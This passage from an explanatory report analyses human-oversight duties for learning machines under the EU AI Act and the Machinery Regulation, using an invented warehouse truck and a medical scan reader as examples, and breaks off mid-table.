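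Recorded images make testing much faster, since a computer can process thousands of them in minutes. But if developers try version after version on the same images, they gradually fit the detector to that collection. The images also become outdated, because people start wearing new jackets that don't appear in them. The maker therefore needs a supply of new images and people to mark them.

A weekly signature is therefore worth little without a test of this size, and the approver cannot make up for missing trials by reading the report more carefully. The maker can reduce the number of trials by updating less often, and four releases a year would need 12,000. It can also add a second form of protection, such as a laser scanner. If the scanner and the detector each miss at most 1 person in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person at most once in 10,000 encounters.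 Demonstrating each rate takes only about 300 clean trials. Independence is doubtful, though, because a dark jacket may also reflect less laser light.

The route program learns every day, so a person cannot approve every change it makes. A person can instead approve the map and speed limits within which it learns, and any proposed change to either.

### From design to retirement

These controls require different people at different times. In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed giving each duty to whoever is best placed to address the risk. It noted that developers may have less control once a system is in use, in which case the duty should pass to the business using it. The work for the invented truck could be divided as follows.

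| Stage | Who oversees | With what information | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The maker's safety engineers | Risk assessment, typical floor plans, working habits | Freeze functions, set limits, leave out a learned part |
| Testing | Testers who did not develop the model; a notified body where the law requires one | Results by posture, clothing and lighting | Refuse release |
| Installation | The maker's technician and the warehouse's safety officer | Site map, walking routes, trial runs | Close aisles, lower speeds, reject the truck |
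| Use | The shift supervisor and the floor staff | Live screen, alarms, route log, their own observations | Halt a truck, pause its learning, take it out of service |
| Update | A named approver at the maker; the warehouse's safety officer | Comparison of versions, trial results | Approve, refuse, postpone, roll back |
| Retirement | The warehouse and the maker | Version history, end date for updates | Shut the truck down, erase what it learned |

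The designer's choices determine what everyone else can do later. A supervisor cannot pause the route program's learning unless the maker has provided a command for it. The supervisor will also hardly notice a new route on a screen that shows forty trucks as identical dots. The EDPS recommends interfaces that give operators enough time to react and avoid overloading them. For the route program, the designer could highlight the routes that have changed since the previous week.

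Testing should include the overseer as well as the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests and warns that checklists are simple to apply but may fail to reduce risks. For example, a trial can measure how long the overseer takes to press a stop button, while a checklist can confirm only that the overseer has one.

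The paper also notes that it is unclear how often oversight needs re-evaluation. For a learning product, it would be sensible to re-evaluate oversight with each update and each change to the site.

AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs so that testers can see whether people notice. The agency would allow this only in test environments, because in normal operation it could cause a real mistake. The EDPS, however, describes a version that runs during live work, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether they caught them. Whether such a test is acceptable during live work depends on how much harm a wrong response could do. Showing a fictional obstacle on the supervisor's screen would delay the warehouse by a minute, while hiding a real person from the detector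 could kill someone.

Installation is the best time to spot the problem with the packing passage. The maker has never seen this warehouse, and the passage looks like any other aisle on a floor plan. The packers know they step backwards into it all morning, so whoever draws the map of permitted aisles should ask them. AESIA expects the business using a system to run its own acceptance tests, and the truck's tests should take place during a normal shift, with people at the tables.

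Once the truck is in use, its supervisor needs more than a stop button to be effective. The EDPS lists four conditions, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the authority to override the system and intentions that fit the role. A supervisor whose bonus depends on pallets moved per shift may have the means and the information but still hesitate to halt a truck. The warehouse can at least remove that incentive. It can also log what the system proposed and what the person did, as AESIA recommends, so that a later reviewer can see which interventions were common.

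An update changes the supervisor's job as well as the truck. A supervisor who has learned that the trucks slow down before a certain corner may be wrong after the next update. AESIA advises particular care with each new version of the data or model, and the maker should tell supervisors in plain words what will look different. The warehouse needs to be able to postpone an update during its busiest week, but it should not be able to postpone indefinitely one that repairs a dangerous fault. The maker may therefore have to set a date after which an unrepaired truck will no longer start.

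The AI HLEG includes disposal in its definition of the lifecycle, but this stage is easy to forget. The truck's motors may outlast the maker's support for its software. Once updates end, nobody will retrain the detector for new clothing or lighting, and the warehouse has to decide whether the remaining protection is good enough. If it sells the truck to another warehouse, the learned travel times and the map of permitted aisles will not match the new building. The seller should erase both, and the buyer should repeat the installation checks.

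## What does the AI Act require of makers and users?

The AI Act of 2024 makes much of this work a legal duty, but only for high-risk AI systems. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. A family that uses a learning toy at home is not a deployer, so nobody in the home has the deployer's duties. The Act covers products whether or not they learn after sale, since it defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

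### Which products the Act covers

Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product governed by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third party, such as a notified body, to assess the product before sale. Since July 2026, a third-party check that concerns only other risks, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second condition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change to the Act before most of its high-risk rules had begun to apply.

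Annex I has two lists. Section A now contains eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in these products, and whoever assesses the product checks compliance with both the Act and the sector law. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. For products under those laws, the Act's requirements take effect only when legislators or the Commission write them into the sector law.

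The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Act's oversight rules no longer apply directly to the warehouse truck, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The Act's rules do apply directly to medical software that marks suspicious tissue on scans, which a radiologist then reads with the marks displayed. This software is high-risk because it is itself a medical device and a notified body must assess it, so nobody has to show that it is a safety component.

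Uses listed in Annex III, such as using software to rank job applicants, are high-risk whether or not product law applies.

| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | How the oversight rules reach it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III use | Recruitment, remote biometric identification | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Product under Section A | Toys, lifts, medical devices | Directly, within the sector's own assessment | 2 August 2028 |
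| Product under Section B | Machinery, cars, trains, aircraft | Through the sector law | Set by the sector law; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

Legislators originally set dates of August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. They postponed both, mainly because the standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities.

The Act applies to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the date the first unit went on the market counts for every unit of that model. A company that sells its first scan reader in July 2028 could therefore go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the oversight requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital does not explain whether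 a product that has retrained itself still has the same design.

### What counts as a safety component

A part is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction may endanger people or property. The original Act did not define "safety function". The European Union has now limited the term to parts whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, and the provider determines that purpose. The accompanying recital excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety.

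The new Article 6(1a) contains a similar exclusion, but Article 6(1b) limits it. If a system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, the system is a safety component even if its maker sells it as a convenience. The maker cannot freely redescribe the system's purpose later, because under the Act that purpose depends on the instructions, advertising and technical documentation together. If the maker advertised in a brochure that the truck's route program keeps trucks away from people, the program would have a safety function.

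The truck's detector clearly qualifies. The route program counts as performance optimisation, so its status now depends on whether its failure would endanger someone. The maker could argue that a failure would endanger no one, because the detector and brakes stop the truck wherever the program sends it. An authority could reply that the detector misses some people, and that a miss is more likely to injure someone if the program sends trucks behind the packers' backs.

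The maker can also argue that the program has not suffered a "failure or malfunctioning" when it learns to use the packers' passage, because it has found a shorter route, as its designers intended. The text does not make clear whether a harmful but successful optimisation counts as a malfunction, and courts may have to decide. The question matters for learning products generally, because makers often describe the parts that go on learning after sale as optimisation.

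### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 contains the Act's main rules on human oversight. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider of the scan reader can meet this duty even if a hospital later gives its radiologists ten seconds per scan, because the duty is to make oversight possible. Other provisions cover the hospital.

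Under the second paragraph, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. Oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider that has tested its software on too few scans therefore cannot use the radiologist's oversight as an excuse.

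Under the third paragraph, the measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Providers can build measures into the product where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the scan reader, the provider would build in a button that hides the marks, and the hospital would carry out a rule that radiologists first look at each scan without them. The provider must identify the measures before sale, whichever kind it chooses. Because the text allows "either one or both", the provider has considerable freedom to leave work to its customers.

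The fourth paragraph lists what the product must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The truck appears in the table for comparison.

| The overseer must be able to | Radiologist with the scan reader | Supervisor of the trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that it performs worse on dense tissue | Knows that the detector misses more crouching people |
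| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Searches the unmarked areas too | Does not take a green icon as proof of a clear aisle |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of cancer | Knows what a new-route alert means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reports a marked scan as clear | Sends a truck another way |
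| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switches the marks off and reads unaided | Halts a truck without blocking a fire exit |

None of these abilities concerns what a product learns. An overseer can reverse an output, but Article 14 does not mention refusing a new version, pausing the learning or restoring an earlier state. A provider could argue that its stop button meets the requirement that an overseer can interrupt the system, even though the truck will choose the same passage after a restart. The better reading is that oversight must be effective against the risks the product presents, including the risk from learning if it learns on site, but a maker has to infer this from the general wording.

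Recital 73 of the AI Act recommends built-in constraints that the system cannot override. It also recommends that the system respond to the human operator and help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals explain a law but do not create duties by themselves. A notified body could therefore use the recital to interpret Article 14, but could hardly reject a product for lacking built-in constraints if the provider had controlled the risk in another way.

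The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a station with a list of missing people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer. According to the recital, the two may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their checks automatically. The rule can be waived if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can have some of the most serious consequences.

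### The duties before and after

Article 14 covers oversight during use. Other articles extend the duties to design and the rest of the product's life, and the Digital Omnibus left most of them unchanged.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life and update it regularly. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This order limits the freedom that Article 14 seems to allow. If a lower speed limit would prevent a collision, the provider cannot simply ask a supervisor to watch more carefully. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set in advance.

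Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's accuracy, known limits, oversight measures and any maintenance, including software updates. They must also describe any changes that the provider planned and had assessed before sale. A hospital can prepare for a new version of the scan reader only if the instructions explain what may change.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system in use and support the provider's monitoring after sale. For a learning product, a useful log would include each new version and, for the truck, each new route. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the product's purpose and is at least six months. Deployers have the same duty for the logs they control. Six months would be too short for the scan reader,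 because a tumour that the software missed may be found years later.

Of these provisions, only Article 15(4) was written specifically for systems that keep learning after sale. It requires their developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. This narrow wording may not cover the loop that makes crouching people rarer in the detector's training data. The detector in the truck is frozen while the maker trains a copy elsewhere, so one could argue that the system on the market does not "continue to learn" at all. Article 10, on training data, helps close this gap by requiring providers to look for biases that may affect health and safety, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

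Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. This would apply, for example, when it buys a new scanner whose images are sharper than those used to train the software. The hospital must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

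The European Union has relaxed the separate duty to make staff knowledgeable about AI. Companies must now take measures to support staff in learning about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. This does not affect Article 26, so a hospital still needs competent overseers for the scan reader, but it no longer has to ensure that every employee using a chatbot understands AI well.

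Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from deployers, and to check whether the systems still meet the requirements. The findings feed into the provider's risk assessment under Article 9. If several hospitals report that the scan reader misses more tumours in younger patients, the provider has to reassess that risk even though the software has not changed. This makes Article 72 one of the few provisions that can deal with distribution shift. But it depends on deployers noticing the problem, and they are only told to look for what the instructions mention. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus removed an earlier plan for a binding template.

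Some of these duties may not apply to every product under Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a sector law already gives equivalent or better protection, and it may limit the Act's corresponding requirements in those cases. It can limit Article 14 in this way, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

### Standards and guidance in late 2026

Providers would normally look to a harmonised standard to learn how much oversight is enough. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. By late October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared in the Official Journal. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the provider's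 internal procedures, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Even full compliance with it does not tell a provider what its overseers need on their screens.

The standard on human oversight is hard to find because its number has changed. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists an earlier plan in which prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and oversight together. Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3, a draft that was open for comment until October 2026. DIN says the draft contains requirements and guidance, is not specific to any sector, and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will therefore probably help makers more than users such as hospitals and warehouses.

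Related drafts are moving at a similar pace. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the logging draft had reached the same stage by June, and a parallel international standard was close to approval. Comments on a draft international guide, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), closed in February 2026. An international guide gives no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts and cites it as a harmonised standard.

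The delay affects how makers can have their products assessed. Some laws in Section A let a maker assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the maker may do this only if it has also followed standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Without a standard or specification on oversight, the maker will have to go to a notified body, which could hurt small makers most.

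The standards bodies also face criticism for working out of public view. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how they develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for human oversight because the people who write the standard will largely decide what "effective" oversight means in practice.

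The Commission's guidance has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk. It published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft defines "safety component" independently of sector laws. A part could therefore be a safety component under machinery law but not under the AI Act, or vice versa. The draft predates the new definition of July 2026, so makers should be careful with its examples. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

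The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the requirements themselves, including Article 14, and the Omnibus extended this task to deployers' duties. No such guidance on Article 14 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some deployers of Annex III systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use and describe how they will carry out human oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The template will not help users of products that are high-risk only under Article 6(1). They can turn to national guidance, such as AESIA's in Spain, but authorities in other countries need not follow it.

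### Can anyone test whether oversight is effective?

The Act requires effective oversight but does not define it or set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A provider might satisfy a lenient assessor with a stop button, a manual and a training video. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warned about this risk of relying on checklists.

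Product laws set goals and leave the figures, such as a stopping distance for brakes, to standards, and in principle the AI Act can do the same for human oversight. But engineers had long agreed on how to measure brakes. There is no comparable agreement on how to measure a person's oversight of a system, so the standards bodies have to reach one while they write the standard.

Under Article 14(2), oversight is supposed to reduce risk, so a tester can measure it by comparing the errors that occur with and without the overseer. Suppose scan-reading software is wrong on 200 of 10,000 scans. The radiologist catches 70% of these errors, which leaves 60. If the radiologist also wrongly overrules 1% of the 9,800 correct results, that adds 98 errors, for a total of 158. Oversight has then reduced errors by about a fifth. If the radiologist wrongly overrules 2%, the total is 256, which is worse than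 the software alone.

In general, let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer catches and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. The error rate after oversight is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

and oversight reduces the number of errors only if f is smaller than ec/(1 − e). In the example the limit is about 1.4%. The better the software becomes, the lower this limit falls, so an overseer who was useful for one version may do harm with the next. A count is not the whole answer either, because a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan. The tester has to weigh the errors by the harm they cause, and people will disagree about the weights.

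Such a test is feasible, but collecting 100 errors from ordinary work would take about 5,000 scans, and someone would need to establish the correct answer for each. Testers can plant errors to save time, though radiologists who expect them may be more alert than usual. Even with 100 errors, a measured catch rate of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

The more serious difficulty is that a provider may test oversight before sale under easier conditions than those at the hospital. The provider might use rested radiologists who have an hour for twenty scans, while the hospital may have one tired radiologist and a hundred scans. The notified body assesses the provider's evidence, and the Act does not require anyone to repeat the test under the hospital's conditions before use. "Effective" oversight is easier to test for than critics of the term suggest, but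 the Act sets no pass mark.

### Do the duties fall on people without power?

Another criticism is that the Act relies on people who can change very little. For example, a supervisor who stops forty trucks in the busiest week has to explain the lost hours to a manager. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human in the loop "needs a real job". An overseer without time, information and standing is mainly someone to blame after an accident.

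The Act imposes these duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. A company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The deployer must give its overseers authority as well as training, and a supervisor who needs a manager's approval for every stop lacks that authority. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act, but they do not clearly protect someone who stops a machine and turns out to have been wrong, which overseers are more likely to worry about. A radiologist may also be liable under national law for a missed tumour, whatever the Act requires of the hospital.

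A similar imbalance exists between companies. The hospital has to supervise software it did not design and often cannot inspect, using whatever interface the provider supplied. Providers must first reduce risks through design, which should stop them from passing on problems they could have solved themselves. The Omnibus has also strengthened suppliers' duty to agree in writing on the information and technical access a provider needs. That agreement is between the provider and its suppliers, so a hospital that wants better controls still has to negotiate for them or buy another product.

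This part of the Act may not apply to the truck. The recital on machinery in the European Union's Digital Omnibus lists the provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. The list includes Article 14 and the duties on logs and monitoring after sale, but not Article 26. The truck's maker would have to make oversight possible, but the warehouse's duty to appoint a supervisor with enough authority would have to come from other law, such as general workplace safety rules.

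## What do the machinery rules require of machines that learn?

The rules for the warehouse truck therefore come mostly from machinery law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers learning in more detail than the EU's other product laws. It will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French briefing on occupational safety published after the July 2026 amendments, still gives that date.

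The new machinery regulation has no transition period, according to *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation from the law firm Osborne Clarke (Launer and Karrasch, 2026). A truck that the maker supplies on 19 January 2027 only has to meet the old directive, but an identical truck supplied the next day must meet the new regulation. The AI Act is more lenient because it applies based on the date of the first unit of a model.

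The old directive assumed that a machine had a driver or operator. The regulation adds a category, autonomous mobile machinery, for machines that perform all their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator, and provides for a supervisor to oversee them. It also has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define. The truck's route program clearly has such behaviour, because it learns on site. Lawyers, certifiers and industry disagree about whether the term also covers models like the truck's detector, which the maker freezes before sale.

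### Foreseeing what a machine will learn

The essential requirements in Annex III begin with the risk assessment, which must include hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, as an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. In the January 2023 compromise text on the European Commission's proposal, the negotiators added a recital that the assessment should also address software updates the maker already foresees.

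This duty is narrower than the one the Commission considered in 2021, when it wanted makers to plan out or at least frame all potential future states of a machine. It makes more sense to apply "intended" to the learning and "foreseeable" to the results. The truck's maker could argue that it intended shorter journeys, not a route behind the packers' backs, but the program found that route by doing what its designers built it to do. The maker may never have seen this warehouse, but it can foresee that some customers will have people working beside an aisle.

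The assessment must also cover interactions between machines that work together as a whole, which could include forty trucks under one control program. If they all learn the same shortcut, a passage that is tolerable with one truck an hour may become dangerous with one every two minutes, which an assessment of a single truck would not show.

### Limits on learning, and records of it

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains most of the rules on learning. Some apply to every control system and others only to machines with self-evolving behaviour.

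| Requirement | Applies to | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sets the limits of safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could cause a hazardous situation | All machines | The route program cannot raise the speed limit near rack ends |
| A log of interventions and safety-software versions covers the five years after each upload | All machines | Shows which detector version was running when an accident happened |
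| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machines | The truck carries pallets and stays on its map |
| The machine records data on safety-related decisions, which must remain available for one year | Self-evolving machines | Shows whether the detector reported a person before a collision |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Self-evolving machines | A technician can remove a dangerous route preference |

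The ban on hazardous changes applies expressly during the machine's "learning phase", another undefined term. Taken literally, the ban is very strict, because in machine safety a hazardous situation usually means any circumstance that exposes a person to a hazard, and almost any new route through a busy warehouse could do that. A more workable reading allows changes within limits that the maker has assessed and found safe. The truck could then learn to use the packers' passage only if the maker had considered such passages and made the truck slow enough for them. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies a similar principle in its testing guidance, under which systems that learn continuously must not have a dangerous influence on safety functions.

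The rule on task and movement space restricts a machine less than it seems to, because the maker defines both. If the map includes the packers' passage, a truck that drives there stays within its movement space. A maker could also leave the machine free to learn more by defining the task broadly, as "handling goods" instead of "carrying pallets between marked points". But a broader definition requires a longer risk assessment, because the maker has to cover everything the machine could learn to do within it.

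Makers must meet these requirements as far as the state of the art allows. If they cannot fully meet an objective, they must come as close to it as possible. This allowance could matter for machine learning, where even a careful maker cannot prove that a detector will never miss anyone. It doesn't excuse leaving out a simple measure, such as a fixed speed limit.

The two recording duties are meant for the authorities. The maker must be able to use the data to demonstrate conformity if an authority makes a reasoned request, but neither duty gives the warehouse or its supervisor a right to see the data. Both also focus on safety software. The machine would record the detector's decisions before a collision, but it might not record why the route program sent the truck into the passage, because choosing a route is not a safety function. Section 1.1.9 might fill part of this gap because it requires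 machines to collect evidence of modifications to their software or configuration, though it isn't clear that learned travel times count as either.

The duty to make correction possible goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, because a stop button alone would hardly satisfy it. A maker could comply by letting a technician pause the learning, delete the travel times or restore an earlier state. The regulation does not specify who must be able to do this. That can hardly include every operator, since operators are not allowed to make changes that could cause a hazard. The maker will probably reserve correction for its own technicians or trained warehouse staff, and must then ensure that one of them is available when the trucks are running.

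### Telling people what the machine will do

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people, including to their words, gestures, facial expressions or body movements. The machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, for instance by indicating what it will do and why.

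This is fairly easy for the route program. The truck could display "Turning left into packing passage: saves 40 seconds", which would be accurate because the program compares travel times. It is harder for a detector with millions of parameters. The truck can display that it is braking because it has detected a person, but not why the detector classified a particular shape as a person or, more importantly, why it did not classify another shape as one.

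The duty to announce plans covers only operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The packers do none of these things, so although the truck must respond to them appropriately, it need not tell them its plans. A message on a technician's tablet would satisfy the duty, even though the packers need to know that a truck is coming. A sensible maker would add a light or sound that people on the floor can notice.

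### The supervisor of a driverless machine

Autonomous mobile machinery must have, where relevant, a "supervisory function", which lets a person receive information from the machine and give it a few orders from a distance. Section 3.2.4 requires this information to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning throughout the area where it travels and works. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.

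The supervisor therefore needs to see where each truck is, what it is doing and whether it has stopped in a safe place. Forty identical dots on a floor plan would not be enough. The requirement to warn of unforeseen situations is hard to meet, because the truck sends no alert about a packer its detector has missed. A camera showing the passage would at least give the supervisor a chance to notice the packer.

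The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must not allow any other action, so the supervisor cannot use it to raise the truck's speed, switch off its detector, or correct what the truck has learned. Someone has to correct the learning through another part of the system, so a supervisor who spots the new route can halt the trucks but may have to call a technician to close the passage.

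These orders must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and when the protective devices are working. This makes sense for starting a truck, because someone could be standing in front of it. But the condition also covers stopping and, read literally, would block the remote stop if the camera failed, when the supervisor might want it most. Other provisions require that a failure of the communication link not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker can therefore choose a better design and program the truck to stop by itself when the picture disappears.

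The machine must not be able to operate if its supervisory function is inactive. This rule is unusually firm, but it applies to the function rather than the supervisor. The regulation defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance, so nobody has to watch all the time, and a truck could presumably run while its supervisor was away, as long as the screen was on. The maker could have the supervisor confirm every ten minutes that someone is present, but the regulation does not require this.

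The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's order. If the supervisor tells a truck to move to a safe position and a worker steps into its path, the truck must still brake. The maker therefore cannot rely on a supervisor in place of fences or sensors. The machine must operate in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices at the edge, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

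### Watching without staring

Other parts of Annex III seem to discourage the supervision that section 3.2.4 requires. Under the ergonomic rules, the maker has to avoid both monitoring that requires lengthy concentration and a pace of work set by the machine. Section 1.6.4 requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene.

The last of these conflicts least with supervision. It belongs to the rules on maintenance and mainly keeps people from having to reach into machines, so a remote stop command does not undermine it. The rule on concentration is harder to satisfy, since a supervisor must concentrate for hours to keep a complete view of forty trucks at every moment. The text protects "the operator", which arguably excludes a supervisor, but that reading would deny protection to the person whose job is mostly watching.

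Alerts, which the definition of the supervisory function mentions, offer a way out, but they can set the pace of work too. Suppose each of forty trucks sends one alert every two hours, which makes 20 an hour, and each takes the supervisor two minutes. The supervisor is then busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If the alerts arrive at random, two out of three come while the supervisor is still dealing with an earlier one. For a single person who takes a fixed time s per alert and is busy for a share ρ of the time, queueing theory gives an average wait of

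ρs / (2(1 − ρ)) = (2/3 × 2) / (2 × 1/3) = 2 minutes.

Halving the number of alerts cuts the average wait to half a minute. The maker has to decide which events should trigger an alert and how many trucks one person can supervise, because the regulation sets no maximum. Harmonised standards may eventually help. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered*, the Commission's request for machinery standards covers psychological stress and cognitive workload.

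### When a notified body must assess the machine

Makers generally assess their own machines, but Annex I lists exceptions in two parts. For products in Part B, such as circular saws and chainsaws, the maker can still do the assessment itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For the six categories in Part A, the maker must always involve a notified body.

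Two of the six points concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" when a maker sells them separately. Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems. For a forklift truck, for example, it would not need to examine the forks or tyres.

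*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a talk by a policy officer at the German machinery association VDMA, describes the three procedures available for Part A. In the first, the notified body examines a specimen or design, and the maker then ensures that production matches it. In the second, the notified body assesses the maker's whole quality system. The third is an examination of each machine, which might suit a custom-built robot but hardly a series of several hundred trucks.

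Certificates under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants heard that makers can obtain a supplementary certificate limited to AI, cybersecurity or both. A maker would not have to repeat tests on parts the new requirements don't affect.

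A notified body cannot test an AI system the way it would test a relay. According to an article in DGUV Forum (2025), classical methods cannot rigorously prove that an AI system is safe, because tiny changes in the surroundings can sometimes greatly affect its decisions. This also applies to models that have stopped learning. An assessor can still check whether the maker used suitable data, ran enough trials and added a second form of protection.

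### Does "self-evolving" cover a model frozen before sale?

The number of machines that points 5 and 6 cover depends on whether systems with fixed parameters are exempt. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, writes that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters and only a small subset continue to learn. If the fixed systems are exempt, compulsory assessment applies to few products.

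Launer and Karrasch support the narrow reading. In their view, a system that has finished training and no longer evolves does not have self-evolving behaviour. A maker could then assess a built-in frozen detector without a notified body, even if people's lives depended on it.

In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, Intertek argues for a broader, "capability-based" reading, under which even a model trained in advance may qualify if it shows adaptive behaviour in operation. Intertek sells certification, so it has an interest in this reading, just as machine makers and their lawyers have an interest in the narrower one. The argument needs a clearer definition of "adaptive". A frozen detector reacts differently to different images, but so does a conventional program, and the detector will always give the same output for the same input.

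Both sides can appeal to recital 55, which Gorenflos López quotes in full. Under the recital, compulsory third-party assessment of safety software should apply only to systems with self-evolving behaviour, not to software that can neither learn nor evolve and that someone has programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. Supporters of the narrow reading can rely on the first part, since a frozen detector can no longer learn. Supporters of the broad reading can rely on the word "and", which makes exemption depend on two conditions. The detector meets only one of them, because its rules came from training data and so nobody "programmed" it in the ordinary sense. Gorenflos López notes that many gradations are possible between these extremes and leaves them open.

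The legislative history doesn't show whether the legislators meant to exclude every model that stops learning before sale. In its *Letter to Deputy Permanent Representatives* (2022), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explained that the present wording came from the Council. ETUC preferred this wording to Parliament's, although many unions still favoured the Commission's original definition, which was closer to the draft AI Act. The legislators therefore moved away from covering AI in general. In 2025 ETUC called Annex I clear and described it as covering AI in safety functions, but did not discuss frozen models.

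The narrow reading fits the wording better. If every product of machine learning were self-evolving, the legislators would not have needed to add "self-evolving" to "using machine learning approaches". Annex III also links the term to an "intended evolution" after sale, which a frozen model does not have. However, the broad reading better serves the purpose of the rules, because a detector that fails to detect people in dark jackets is dangerous whether or not it is still learning.

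For the truck, the consequences depend on how the maker obtains the detector.

| Learned part | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
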